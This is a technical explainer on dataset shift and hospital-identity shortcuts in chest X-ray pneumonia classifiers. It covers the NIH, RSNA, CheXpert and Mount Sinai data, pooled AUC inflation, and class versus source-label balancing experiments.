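The last case is a hospital that takes X-rays in bed only for its sickest patients. A researcher who collects only those images introduces three shifts. The patients are sicker than average, which is selection shift. More of them have pneumonia, which is prevalence shift, but not a pure one, because they also have more of the other conditions that whiten the lungs, so the negatives look different too. Nearly all the images are AP views, so comparing them with images of standing patients also involves acquisition shift.

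### Classifying the pairs

| Pair | Acquisition | Prevalence | Label definition | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH and RSNA | Almost none | 1.3% and 22.5% positive, because of labels and selection | Reports and radiologists' readings | RSNA images chosen by NIH label |
| NIH and CheXpert | Different views and processing | 1.3% and 2.7% positive, or 11.1% with CheXpert's uncertain cases | Different rules for doubtful reports | Trial volunteers and general hospital patients |
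| CheXpert and RSNA | Different views and processing | 2.7% and 22.5% positive | Reports and radiologists' readings | General hospital patients and a selection of trial volunteers |

The NIH and RSNA images are so similar that Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, could match them by comparing pixels. The two collections differ mainly in how their images were selected. An NIH image with a pneumonia-like label had more than a 50% chance of being in the RSNA collection, compared with 12% for an image with no finding.

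For this pair, selection raised the share of images with the NIH's pneumonia label from 1.3% to 3.0%, and relabelling the selected images then raised the positive share to 22.5%. The labels account for most of the difference, and pneumonia did not become more common at the hospital.

The NIH and CheXpert collections differ in all four ways. The prevalence shift is the hardest to measure because the two positive shares come from different labelling rules. Even if both shares were 2%, the hospitals could have very different rates of pneumonia. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues called problems where P(x | y) and P(y) change together "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". There is still no general way to infer the new distribution from the training data without further assumptions.

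### Why one drop in accuracy does not identify its cause

Accuracy depends on both the classifier and the joint distribution of images and labels. Because accuracy is a single number, many different distributions give the same value.

Any one of the four shifts can lower accuracy by the same amount. The table below starts with the earlier classifier and changes one thing at a time. The numbers are invented to show that the drop in accuracy alone may not be enough to identify the cause.

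| What changes | Correct | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 896 of 1,000 | 89.6% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Prevalence: half of the patients have pneumonia | 850 of 1,000 | 85.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Acquisition: a new scanner adds 46 false alarms | 850 of 1,000 | 85.0% | 80.0% | 85.2% |
| Label definition: a more lenient radiologist relabels 46 low-scoring negatives as pneumonia | 850 of 1,000 | 85.0% | 37.2% | 89.5% |
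| Selection: 307 low-scoring patients without pneumonia never have an X-ray | 589 of 693 | 85.0% | 80.0% | 85.3% |

The fall in accuracy from 89.6% to 85.0% is not enough to tell these cases apart. Sensitivity and specificity help, since they do not change under a pure prevalence shift and, in this example, they also distinguish the new radiologist from the other cases. They do not separate the new scanner from the missing patients, which give almost identical results.

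In practice, the shifts also occur together, so a drop in performance may have several causes. Carloni, Tsaftaris and Colantonio (2024), in *CROCODILE*, trained a standard network on NIH, CheXpert and PadChest, a Spanish collection, and tested it on MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston. The network's AUC for pneumonia fell from 0.678 to 0.536. They attribute such drops to differences in scanner settings or patients. Both explanations are plausible, but the datasets were also labeled by different methods, and the experiment did not hold the labeling method fixed. The drop in AUC rules out a pure prevalence shift, because AUC depends only on P(x | y), but any of the other three shifts could explain the result.

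Results across several findings and collections help more in identifying the kind of shift than a single drop in performance does. Cohen and colleagues trained networks on several collections and tested each network on the others, for up to 18 findings. Enlarged hearts, oedema and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) transferred well. For pneumonia, networks trained elsewhere did well on one another's collections but poorly on the NIH's. They argue that a difference in the images would have affected the findings more evenly, so the problem must be the labels. They also chose the best threshold for each test set, so badly placed thresholds can't explain the poor results.

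This is good evidence that labels matter, but image differences may matter too. A change in contrast could hide a faint opacity while leaving an enlarged heart easy to see. Cohen and colleagues kept only one image per patient, which left 168 pneumonia positives in the NIH collection, so their NIH results for pneumonia are probably noisy.

### Controls that can separate the causes

To find out how much one kind of shift contributes, researchers need a comparison in which only that kind changes.

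Scoring the same predictions on the same images against two sets of labels can reveal a shift in label definitions, because any difference in the score must come from the labels. On the 26,684 images that Bernhardt and colleagues matched, a program that reproduced the NIH's pneumonia label perfectly would have an accuracy of 100% against the NIH labels and 77.2% against the RSNA labels. Its balanced accuracy would fall from 100% to 52%, where guessing would give 50%. A real network would probably do better on the RSNA labels, because its scores are graded and it may give a hazy lung a higher score than a clear one even when neither has the NIH's pneumonia label.

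Cohen and colleagues found the same disagreement, with an F1 of only 10% between the two sets of pneumonia labels. A Google team had also relabelled some NIH images by hand, and its labels agreed much better with the RSNA labels, with an F1 of 73% for opacity, the one finding they shared. Careless RSNA readers are therefore unlikely to explain the low agreement on pneumonia.

The same control for NIH and CheXpert would require one group of radiologists to read a sample of images from each hospital under the same instructions. Comparing the existing labels is not enough, because no image is in both collections.

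For prevalence, researchers can resample the test sets until they have the same share of positives. Roschewitz and colleagues built this into an automatic test that needs no labels from the new hospital. It works in three steps:

1. Compare the classifier's scores on old and new images, and separately compare image features from a network trained without disease labels.
2. If either comparison shows a difference, estimate the new prevalence from the scores and resample the old images to match it.
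3. Compare again. If the difference in features has gone, the cause was prevalence. If it remains, the images themselves have changed, and the scores help to show whether prevalence changed too.

In simulations with X-rays, mammograms and eye photographs, Roschewitz and colleagues' method correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts with 1,000 test images. When they changed both prevalence and the proportion of women, it identified the combined shift in 97% of tests on RSNA images and 75% on PadChest. They acknowledge that it cannot tell a change of patients from a change of scanner. It would also miss a change in label definition that did not affect the images, because it uses only the images and the classifier's scores.

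Detecting a change in P(y | x) requires labels from the new hospital. *WATCH* (2025) describes a system with one monitor for harmful shifts and a second that checks only the inputs. If the main monitor raises an alarm and the input monitor does not, the likely cause is a change in P(y | x). This inference is reliable only if the input monitor is sensitive enough to detect changes in the inputs. In experiments by Roschewitz and colleagues, a test that compared only the classifier's scores caught fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women in chest X-ray data, so the absence of an alarm can be weak evidence that the inputs are unchanged.

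The simplest control for acquisition shift is to compare AP images with AP images and PA with PA. *TorchXRayVision* (2021), a free software library for chest X-ray collections, has a filter for this and another that keeps one image per patient. Matching views matters for NIH and CheXpert because AP images are much more common in CheXpert. It does not remove the difference in contrast processing, so researchers would also have to apply the same processing to both collections. Even then, AP patients at the two hospitals may not be equally ill, so the comparison still mixes some selection shift with acquisition shift. X-raying the same patients on both hospitals' equipment would separate the two better, but the public collections do not include such images.

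Selection is easiest to control when the rule is known. Shih and colleagues published theirs, so a researcher could approximate the mix of patients in the full NIH collection by weighting each RSNA image by the inverse of its chance of inclusion. A "no finding" image, which had a 12% chance, would get a weight of about eight. Weighting cannot restore patients who had no chance of inclusion, and no published rule would turn a sample of NIH trial volunteers into a sample of Stanford's patients.

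## How a classifier can use the hospital in place of the disease

If two hospitals report pneumonia at very different rates, knowing which hospital an X-ray came from helps to predict its label. A network trained on images from both can reduce its errors by identifying the hospital, even if it never detects an opacity. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. It predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease, so it can fail to predict the label in other data.

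Zech, Badgeley and colleagues measured this effect across three hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They knew of no earlier study that had tested whether networks for reading X-rays also work at other hospitals.

### Three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues combined the NIH collection with X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from Indiana University's patient care network, 158,323 frontal images in all.

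| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 12,904 | 3,683 |
| Mean age | 46.9 years | 63.2 years | 49.6 years |
| Images labelled pneumonia | 1,353 (1.2%) | 14,515 (34.2%) | 39 (1.0%) |
| Origin of the labels | Software that searched reports | Software trained on 405 hand-labelled reports | People who read the reports |

Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate is 28 times the NIH's, for at least two reasons. Most of its images were taken on inpatient wards with portable scanners, which doctors use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Its labeling software also marked an image positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the NIH software discarded such suspicions, so part of the gap is label-definition shift. The study's preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization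 performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), reports that the Mount Sinai software correctly labeled 34 of 41 reports with pneumonia and 74 of 81 without it.

Zech and colleagues assigned 70% of the NIH and Mount Sinai patients to training, 10% to validation and 20% to testing, so no patient appeared in more than one set. The Indiana files had no patient identifiers, and they kept all of them for external testing. They used CheXNet's design and image size, and trained one version on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both.

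### Internal and external results

The table gives the AUC for pneumonia, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Trained on | NIH test (22,062 images) | Mount Sinai test (8,388) | Both tests pooled (30,450) | Indiana (3,807) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 (0.721–0.778) | 0.695 (0.683–0.706) | 0.773 (0.766–0.780) | 0.725 (0.644–0.807) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 (0.687–0.746) | 0.802 (0.793–0.812) | 0.862 (0.856–0.868) | 0.756 (0.674–0.838) |
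| Both | 0.733 (0.703–0.762) | 0.805 (0.796–0.814) | 0.931 (0.927–0.936) | 0.815 (0.745–0.885) |

Zech and colleagues compared internal and external test scores five times, and the external score was significantly lower in three. The networks trained only at NIH or only at Mount Sinai each scored lower at the other hospital. The network trained on both hospitals' images scored 0.931 on the pooled test and 0.815 at Indiana. Neither single-hospital network's score at Indiana differed significantly from its internal score, but this is weak evidence that they transferred well, because Indiana had only 39 positive images and the intervals there are wide.

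The jointly trained network scored 0.815 at Indiana, the highest of the three networks there and above its own scores within Mount Sinai (0.805) and within the NIH (0.733). The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore needs to be explained by what made the first score so high, rather than by damage from pooling the training data.

### Identifying the hospital from the image

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital system instead of the disease. It classified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images correctly (99.95%), along with 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.59%).

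To find out which parts of an image identified the hospital, Zech and colleagues used the network's last image layer, which divides the X-ray into a grid of 49 regions. They calculated a separate hospital prediction for each region in 100 NIH images. On average, 35.7 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, and every image had at least 21 such regions. The corners were especially informative because technicians often place a metal marker there to show left or right, and its style differs between hospitals. Since the marker was not necessary, Zech and colleagues suggest that subtler differences in technique, processing or file compression may also identify the hospital. The grid overstates how local these clues are, since each region in a deep layer also carries information from the surrounding image.

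Other researchers have since trained networks to identify the source of an image, including one in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* that was almost always right. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) describes a similar test for three collections of breast X-rays. All the images go through the same preprocessing, and the score is balanced accuracy, which gives each collection equal weight. The balanced accuracy of the network that Zech and colleagues trained, calculated from the three figures above, was 98.5%.

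A network that can be trained to identify the hospital will not necessarily use the hospital when trained to detect pneumonia. Whether it does depends on how much the hospital helps predict the pneumonia label.

### An AUC of 0.86 from the hospital alone

After external review of their analysis, Zech and colleagues added a model that ignores the image and gives each X-ray the average pneumonia rate of its hospital, 0.342 for Mount Sinai and 0.012 for the NIH. On the pooled test set, this model had an AUC of 0.861 (0.855–0.866).

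The result follows from counting pairs of one positive and one negative image, with a tie counting as half a correct ranking. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of positive images that come from Mount Sinai, and let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of negative images that do. A random pair can turn out in three ways:

- The positive image is from Mount Sinai and the negative one is from the NIH, which is a correct ranking. The chance of this is TPR × (1 − FPR).
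- Both images are from the same hospital, which is a tie. The chance of this is TPR × FPR + (1 − TPR) × (1 − FPR).
- The positive image is from the NIH and the negative one is from Mount Sinai, which is a wrong ranking and adds nothing.

Adding the first chance to half of the second gives:

AUC = (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2

In the full collections, 14,515 of 15,868 positives come from Mount Sinai, so a classifier that labels every Mount Sinai image positive has a true positive rate of 0.915. Mount Sinai also supplies 27,881 of 138,648 negatives, so the false positive rate is 0.201. The AUC is therefore (1 + 0.915 − 0.201) / 2 = 0.857. This is slightly below 0.861, probably because the test set has a different pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai. The published accuracy, sensitivity and specificity imply a rate of about 36% there, and with that rate the formula gives 0.861.

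Muschelli (2019) shows in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* that the AUC of any yes-or-no predictor equals its balanced accuracy, but warns that the AUC depends heavily on how ties are treated. Most statistical software gives ties half credit. If ties received no credit, the AUC would be sensitivity times specificity, and the trivial model would score only about 0.73.

Ordinary training also rewards a network for using an image's hospital to predict pneumonia. A network that gave every image the overall pneumonia rate of 10.3% would have an average training loss (cross-entropy, the usual measure of error) of 0.331. Giving each image its hospital's rate instead would lower the loss by about a third, to 0.224, without using any information from the lungs.

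The formula also gives the size of the possible shortcut in pooled public collections. With the image counts given earlier, ranking by source alone has an AUC of 0.57 for NIH and CheXpert if uncertain CheXpert labels count as negative, and 0.65 if they count as positive. For RSNA and CheXpert, with uncertain labels as negative, it is 0.71. These shortcuts are smaller than the one in the Mount Sinai and NIH data, but their size depends on how uncertain labels are counted. The shortcut is harder to use for NIH and RSNA because images from the two collections look almost identical.

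### Why a pooled AUC can exceed both hospitals' AUCs

The jointly trained network had an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on NIH images, but 0.931 on the two sets together. The pooled AUC can be higher than both because AUC is computed over pairs of images, and pooling adds pairs whose images come from different hospitals. Pooled accuracy cannot be higher than both hospitals' accuracies, because it is an average of them.

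Kallus and Zhou (2019) show in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* that when a risk score is applied to different groups of people, the pooled AUC is a weighted average of the AUCs for every combination of groups. Each weight is the share of all positives that come from one group times the share of all negatives that come from the other. The same mathematics applies to hospitals. The shares below use the pneumonia rates implied for the test sets.

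| Positive image | Negative image | Share of pairs | Ranking by hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.8% | Always right |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.2% | Tie |
| NIH | NIH | 6.4% | Tie |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.6% | Always wrong |

Only about a quarter of the pairs compare two patients from the same hospital. The pooled score therefore depends mostly on whether a sick patient in New York scores higher than a healthy one in Maryland, which no doctor has to determine.

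The weights can also be used to estimate roughly how often each network correctly ranked pairs of images from different hospitals. The rate was about 79% for the network trained only on NIH images, 89% for the one trained only on Mount Sinai images, and 98% for the one trained on both. Joint training hardly changed the AUC within either hospital, so nearly all of its advantage on the pooled test came from pairs that could be ranked by hospital alone.

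A network can have a higher AUC on the pooled test than at either hospital without having learned this shortcut. The two networks trained at a single hospital did, although their training data could not link the hospital to the disease. Mount Sinai's patients may look sicker on X-ray. For example, 46.1% of its images showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 11.9% at the NIH. The evidence for a shortcut is how much joint training improved the ranking of images from different hospitals while barely changing the ranking within each hospital.

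To correct for this problem, Meisner, Parikh and Kerr (2019) recommend calculating the AUC within each centre and averaging the results, weighted by each centre's share of the positive cases (*Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization*). For the jointly trained network, this centre-adjusted AUC is about 0.80 instead of 0.931. For the trivial model it is exactly 0.5, because that model gives every patient in a hospital the same score.

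An average of hospitals' AUCs also depends on how each hospital is weighted. In *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) tested a model that predicted death after brain injury at 35 European centres. They argue that a score meant to guide decisions within a hospital should be judged on pairs of patients from the same hospital. Their average ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 depending on the weights, so it is safest to report each hospital's AUC along with any average.

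Pooling can also lower the AUC. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018) explains that the pooled curve includes the accuracy of a background variable, such as the hospital, when that variable is linked to the disease. When there is no link, the pooled curve generally lies below the adjusted one, because if scores run higher at one hospital, a healthy patient there can score above a sick patient at another.

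### Changing only the pneumonia rates

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built five artificial cohorts. Each had 10,000 NIH patients and 10,000 Mount Sinai patients, 5% of whom had pneumonia overall. The cohorts differed only in how the positives were divided between the hospitals. They also made the rate equal for men and women, then trained a network on each cohort. The table's last column is calculated with the formula above, and the rest comes from the preprint.

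| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC | AUC from the hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.76 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.76 |

The internal AUC was lowest when the rates were equal and rose as they moved apart in either direction. At Indiana, by contrast, the network trained on equal rates had the highest AUC, and the two trained on the most unequal rates did worse than those trained on less unequal rates.

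The internal test sets had the same artificial pneumonia rates as the training sets, so the internal AUC would have risen even if the networks had become no better at detecting pneumonia. If a network ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and ranked images within each hospital as well as the networks trained there, its AUC would be about 0.90 on the cohort with pneumonia rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH. This is close to the 0.899 that Zech and colleagues measured.

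The evidence that training on unequal pneumonia rates hurt performance at Indiana is weaker than the evidence that it inflated internal scores. For all four unequal cohorts, the internal AUC was significantly higher than the Indiana AUC, but the inflation alone could produce that difference. Comparing the networks' Indiana scores is more direct, and there the intervals overlap, at 0.645 to 0.819 for the network trained on equal rates and 0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest-scoring network. Zech and colleagues do not report a significance test for this comparison. Still, all four networks trained on unequal rates did worse at Indiana than the one trained on equal rates, as expected if they relied on the shortcut.

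### Thresholds and calibration

Zech and colleagues chose a threshold for each test set at which the network detected at least 95% of pneumonias, as a screening programme might. At these thresholds, the jointly trained network had a specificity of 70.6% on the pooled test set, but 45.1% at Mount Sinai, 23.4% at the NIH and 23.0% at Indiana. At Indiana, it would have flagged about 2,900 images without pneumonia to find 38 of the 39 pneumonias.

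The pooled threshold can also hide missed cases. About 92% of the positives in the pooled test came from Mount Sinai, so a threshold that missed 5% of all positives could miss more than half of those at the NIH.

These thresholds are also more favourable than a hospital could expect, because Zech and colleagues chose them using the labels of the test images. A hospital installing a network would have to use a threshold from elsewhere or label some of its own images to choose one.

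The calibration results suggest how badly a threshold chosen at one hospital could fail at another. On a plot of observed frequency against predicted probability, a well-calibrated model has a slope of 1. The slope was 0.047 for the network trained at Mount Sinai and applied to the NIH, so a rise of 20 percentage points in predicted probability corresponded to a rise of only about one point in the share of actual positives. In the opposite direction, the slope was 10.4. Slopes this far from 1 are roughly what one would expect when the share of positives differs 28-fold.

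### What the study could not separate

Zech and colleagues say their main limitation is the lack of detail about the patients. They could not determine which differences between the hospitals biased the networks. All the Indiana patients were outpatients and most of the Mount Sinai images showed inpatients, while the NIH did not report its mix. The labels came from three different methods, so "pneumonia" did not mean the same thing throughout the data, even in the engineered cohorts, which equalised the pneumonia rates. They also had no analysis plan before they started, and their networks had no access to patients' symptoms or history.

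Indiana has few positives, which affects every conclusion about external performance. The three Indiana intervals in the main results are between 0.14 and 0.17 wide, several times wider than those at Mount Sinai, so a real drop in AUC of 0.05 could easily go undetected.

### Shortcuts inside one hospital

A classifier trained and tested at the same hospital can still use the department in place of the disease. Another network, trained to separate Mount Sinai's inpatient portable X-rays from its emergency department ones, classified all 6,254 test images correctly. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1%) than among the emergency department patients (32.8%). Zech and colleagues later inspected the images and found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. The emergency department's files also had black and white reversed and carried distinctive text.

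Several of the same researchers then tested how much a network relied on such clues. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 17,587 hip X-rays. One network identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00, and another detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. They then retested fracture detection on matched sets of patients with and without fractures. Matching on age and sex hardly changed the AUC (0.76), but matching on all the patient variables, such as pain and recent falls, lowered it to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital variables, such as the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order as urgent, it fell to 0.52, about the same as guessing.

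A classifier does not have to rely on shortcuts, however. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on another team's stronger hip-fracture network, and its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching. They had fewer variables to match on for that network, so some shortcuts may have remained, but these could explain little of such a high score.

Confounding is most extreme when all the positive images come from one source and all the negative ones from another. A classifier that recognizes only the source then has a TPR of 1, an FPR of 0 and a perfect AUC. According to *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, researchers came close to this when they built COVID-19 detectors from separate collections of positive and negative X-rays, and most of the detectors' performance came from shortcuts.

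Zech and colleagues warn in the same paper that an external test may not reveal a shortcut that exists at both hospitals. Their example is collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube, so many of the positive NIH images show one. A network that detected the tubes could do well at any hospital that treats collapsed lungs this way, yet miss patients who have just arrived in the emergency department and have no tube.

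## Two meanings of class balance

A classifier gains from identifying the hospital only if the hospital predicts the label. Balancing the training data can remove this link, but researchers use "balanced" for two properties, and only the second removes it. Class balance means that a set has equal numbers of positive and negative images. Source-label independence means that every source (each collection of images in the set) has the same proportion of positive images, so knowing an image's source does not help predict its label.

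### Half positive, or equally positive

In a hypothetical example, sources A and B have 1,000 images each, and a rule labels every image from A positive and every image from B negative without using the image itself. The table gives the number of positives in each source and the rule's AUC, calculated with the earlier formula for a yes-or-no predictor.

| | Same prevalence in A and B | Different prevalence in A and B |
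|---|---|---|
| Half of all images positive | A: 500, B: 500. AUC 0.50 | A: 900, B: 100. AUC 0.90 |
| A tenth of all images positive | A: 100, B: 100. AUC 0.50 | A: 190, B: 10. AUC 0.75 |

The set with 900 positives in one source and 100 in the other is class-balanced overall, but an image's source alone predicts its label correctly 90% of the time. The set with 100 positives in each source is 90% negative, but knowing an image's source doesn't help predict its label.

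The usual way to balance classes is to discard negatives at random, which leaves the hospital as strong a shortcut for predicting pneumonia as before. In the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai images, 91.5% of the positives and 20.1% of the negatives come from Mount Sinai. Random discarding changes neither share, so predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone still gives an AUC of 0.86. With 15,868 images in each class, 82% of Mount Sinai's images would be positive, compared with 10% of the NIH's.

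In the hip-fracture study by Badgeley and colleagues, balancing the classes at random also barely changed the AUC on real predictions. Their test set had 207 fractures among 5,970 X-rays, and the AUC was 0.78. When they discarded negatives at random until half of the set showed a fracture, the AUC was 0.77. It fell to 0.52 only when they matched X-rays with and without fractures on patient and hospital variables.

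Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, make the distinction formal. Balancing the classes makes the label y uniform, and balancing the groups makes the source z uniform, but neither makes y and z independent. For that, researchers need joint balancing, which gives each image the weight

P(y) × P(z) / P(y, z)

For a positive image, the weight is the overall prevalence divided by the prevalence in its own source. In the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai data, a positive NIH image would have a weight of 8.5 and a positive Mount Sinai image a weight of 0.3, and the weighted prevalence would be 10.3% at both hospitals. Instead of weighting, researchers can discard images or fill every training batch with equal numbers of images from each combination of source and label.

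Making every source half positive achieves both kinds of balance but can exclude most of a collection's images. The NIH collection has 1,431 pneumonia positives, so it could supply at most 2,862 of its 112,120 images.

### Eleven mixtures of NIH and CheXpert images

*Demonstrating the Risk of Imbalanced Datasets in Chest X-ray Image-Based Diagnostics* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest test of the difference for pneumonia, because it kept the classes equal throughout and changed only the link between source and label. It took 1,099 pneumonia images and 1,099 images without a pneumonia label from the training patients of each collection, NIH and CheXpert. It drew the NIH negatives at random from "the remaining 13 classes". If that leaves out the images with no finding, as the wording suggests, the network had to distinguish pneumonia from other lung disease, which is harder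 than distinguishing it from a healthy chest.

They then built eleven training sets of 1,099 pneumonia and 1,099 other images. In the first, all the pneumonia images came from CheXpert and all the others from the NIH. With each later set, the share of pneumonia images from the NIH and the share of other images from CheXpert both rose by 10 percentage points, until the eleventh set was the reverse of the first. Every set was half positive and drew half of its images from each hospital. Zech and colleagues had varied prevalence between two hospitals in a similar way, but with only 5% of patients positive.

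Gautam and colleagues trained one network on each mixture and scored all eleven networks on three test sets. The last two columns give the accuracy of a network that has learned only to recognise the hospital.

| Test set | Pneumonia images | Other images | Hospital detector, trained with all pneumonia from the NIH | Hospital detector, trained with all pneumonia from CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
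| NIH pneumonia | NIH | CheXpert | 100% | 0% |
| CheXpert pneumonia | CheXpert | NIH | 0% | 100% |
| Neutral | Half from each | Half from each | 50% | 50% |

At the extremes, the real networks behaved almost exactly like the hospital detectors. When nearly all the pneumonia images in training came from CheXpert, accuracy was almost 100% on the CheXpert pneumonia test, near 0% on the NIH one and 50% on the neutral one. When nearly all came from NIH, the CheXpert and NIH results were reversed. Accuracy on the neutral test peaked at 63.89% for the network trained on the 50-50 mixture, and Gautam and colleagues report a significant drop with even a slight imbalance.

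The results at the extremes are convincing, but the shape of the curve near the middle is less certain. Gautam and colleagues took their CheXpert test images from the collection's official validation set. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020) counted only eight pneumonia positives among the frontal images that CheXpert holds out from training, so the neutral test probably had few CheXpert pneumonia cases. Even with 290 images, the size of the whole NIH test set, an accuracy of 64% would have a standard error of almost three percentage points. Gautam and colleagues also trained only one network per mixture.

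The experiment also gives some idea of which clues the networks used. Each network classifies a new image by comparing its patches with 20 stored patches from training images, ten for each class, and finding the closest matches. Heatmaps show which pixels produced a match. In the 90-10 mixture, where 90% of the pneumonia images came from the NIH, one stored patch for "not pneumonia" matched several kinds of text that Stanford prints on its X-rays. Stored patches still matched text at 60-40, while the 50-50 network's heatmaps concentrated on the middle of the chest.

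The heatmaps are least reliable for the balanced network, though. Gautam and colleagues took the half of each image that the heatmap marked as least important and replaced it with random noise. The match scores fell by 10% and 13% for the two most extreme networks, but by 48% for the balanced one. The balanced network therefore also depended on parts of the image that its heatmap had marked as unimportant.

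Cropping out the text would not stop a network from identifying the hospital either. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, trained a network to tell CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR images apart from NIH or PadChest images. It was right 99.6% of the time from a square of 8 by 8 pixels at the centre of the image.

### Why a 60-40 mixture is enough

Pneumonia is hard to see, so a weak clue about the hospital can be about as useful for predicting the label as the signs of disease. In a 60-40 mixture, predicting the label from the hospital alone is right for 60% of the images, close to the best neutral result of 63.89%. The table gives the approximate make-up of six of the mixtures. Its last column is the factor by which coming from the hospital with more pneumonia images raises the odds that an image is positive.

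| Pneumonia images from the NIH | NIH images, positive / negative | CheXpert images, positive / negative | Accuracy from the hospital alone | Factor on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 550 / 550 | 550 / 550 | 50% | 1 |
| 60% | 659 / 440 | 440 / 659 | 60% | 1.5 |
| 70% | 769 / 330 | 330 / 769 | 70% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 879 / 220 | 220 / 879 | 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 989 / 110 | 110 / 989 | 90% | 9 |
| 100% | 1,099 / 0 | 0 / 1,099 | 100% | No limit |

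Suppose the signs of disease in the lungs indicate the right label 63.89% of the time in both classes. Seeing them multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 0.6389 / 0.3611, or about 1.8. At a 60-40 split, the hospital's factor is 1.5, so a network that weighs both clues correctly will follow the lung signs when the two disagree. At 70-30 the hospital's factor is 2.3, and the network will follow the hospital instead. This is a simplification because real signs vary in strength. A faint opacity changes the odds by much less than a factor of 1.8, so even at 60-40 the hospital determines the prediction in doubtful cases.

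An easier task should therefore tolerate more imbalance. Gautam and colleagues repeated the experiment, this time separating images with no finding from images with any finding, and neutral accuracy reached 73.01% at 50-50. This corresponds to a factor of 2.7, which the hospital's factor exceeds only somewhere between 70-30 and 80-20. As expected, they found a milder version of the same drift towards hospital detection.

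The imbalance in these mixtures is similar to that between the full collections. At 60-40, the odds of pneumonia are 2.25 times as high at one hospital as at the other. In the full NIH and CheXpert collections, the ratio is 2.1 if uncertain CheXpert labels are counted as negative. Counting them as positive raises it to 9.6, between the ratios for the 70-30 and 80-20 mixtures.

### What equal prevalence achieves

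Gautam and colleagues recommend balancing the labels within each source. Compton and colleagues tested that advice on a larger scale, with NIH, CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest images and nine labels. They trained networks on one hospital's images, then on the same images plus a second hospital's. They divided the test images from both hospitals into four groups by hospital and label, and reported each network's accuracy in its worst group. Adding the second hospital's images lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though the test included images from that hospital.

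To equalise prevalence, they discarded negatives from the source with the lower rate. After their processing, pneumonia rates were 1.31% in the NIH images and 2.43% in the CheXpert images, so matching them means discarding about 52,000 of the 113,000 NIH images. This makes the label independent of the source, but the classes remain unbalanced because more than 97% of the remaining images are negative.

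Equalising improved the score in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital's data had lowered it. The network then beat one trained on a single hospital in only 33 of these cases. In the 61 cases where the second hospital's data had raised the score, equalising lowered it in 26, probably because it discarded so much data. When Compton and colleagues held the size of the training set fixed, equalising lowered the score in 16% of comparisons instead of 27%.

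In these tests, adding data from a second hospital seldom helped with pneumonia and often did significant harm, while it almost always helped with an enlarged heart. The median worst-group accuracy was 0.16 for pneumonia and 0.36 for an enlarged heart. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network gains more from using the hospital as a cue when the disease is harder to see, which the odds calculation also implies.

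Equal prevalence may not be enough even with unlimited data, and Schrouff and colleagues show why with images of handwritten digits. They trained networks to decide whether a digit was low or high, and a strip of coloured noise at the top of each image represented the hospital in X-rays. They tested each network on images like those it was trained on and on neutral images, in which the extra clues did not predict the digit.

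| Training images | Accuracy on similar images | Accuracy on neutral images | Worst group, neutral images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour linked to the digit | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Jointly balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Jointly balanced, but a second clue is still linked to the digit | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Jointly balanced, but the colour depends on both the digit and the balanced variable | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

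Joint balancing worked when colour was the only false clue. It failed when a green cross was added whose position was also linked to the digit, because only the colour had been balanced. In the last case, the strip was one colour if the digit was high or the balanced variable was 1, and the other colour if neither was true. Colour alone gives the right answer for three of the four combinations and is always wrong for the fourth, which fits the worst-group accuracy of zero.

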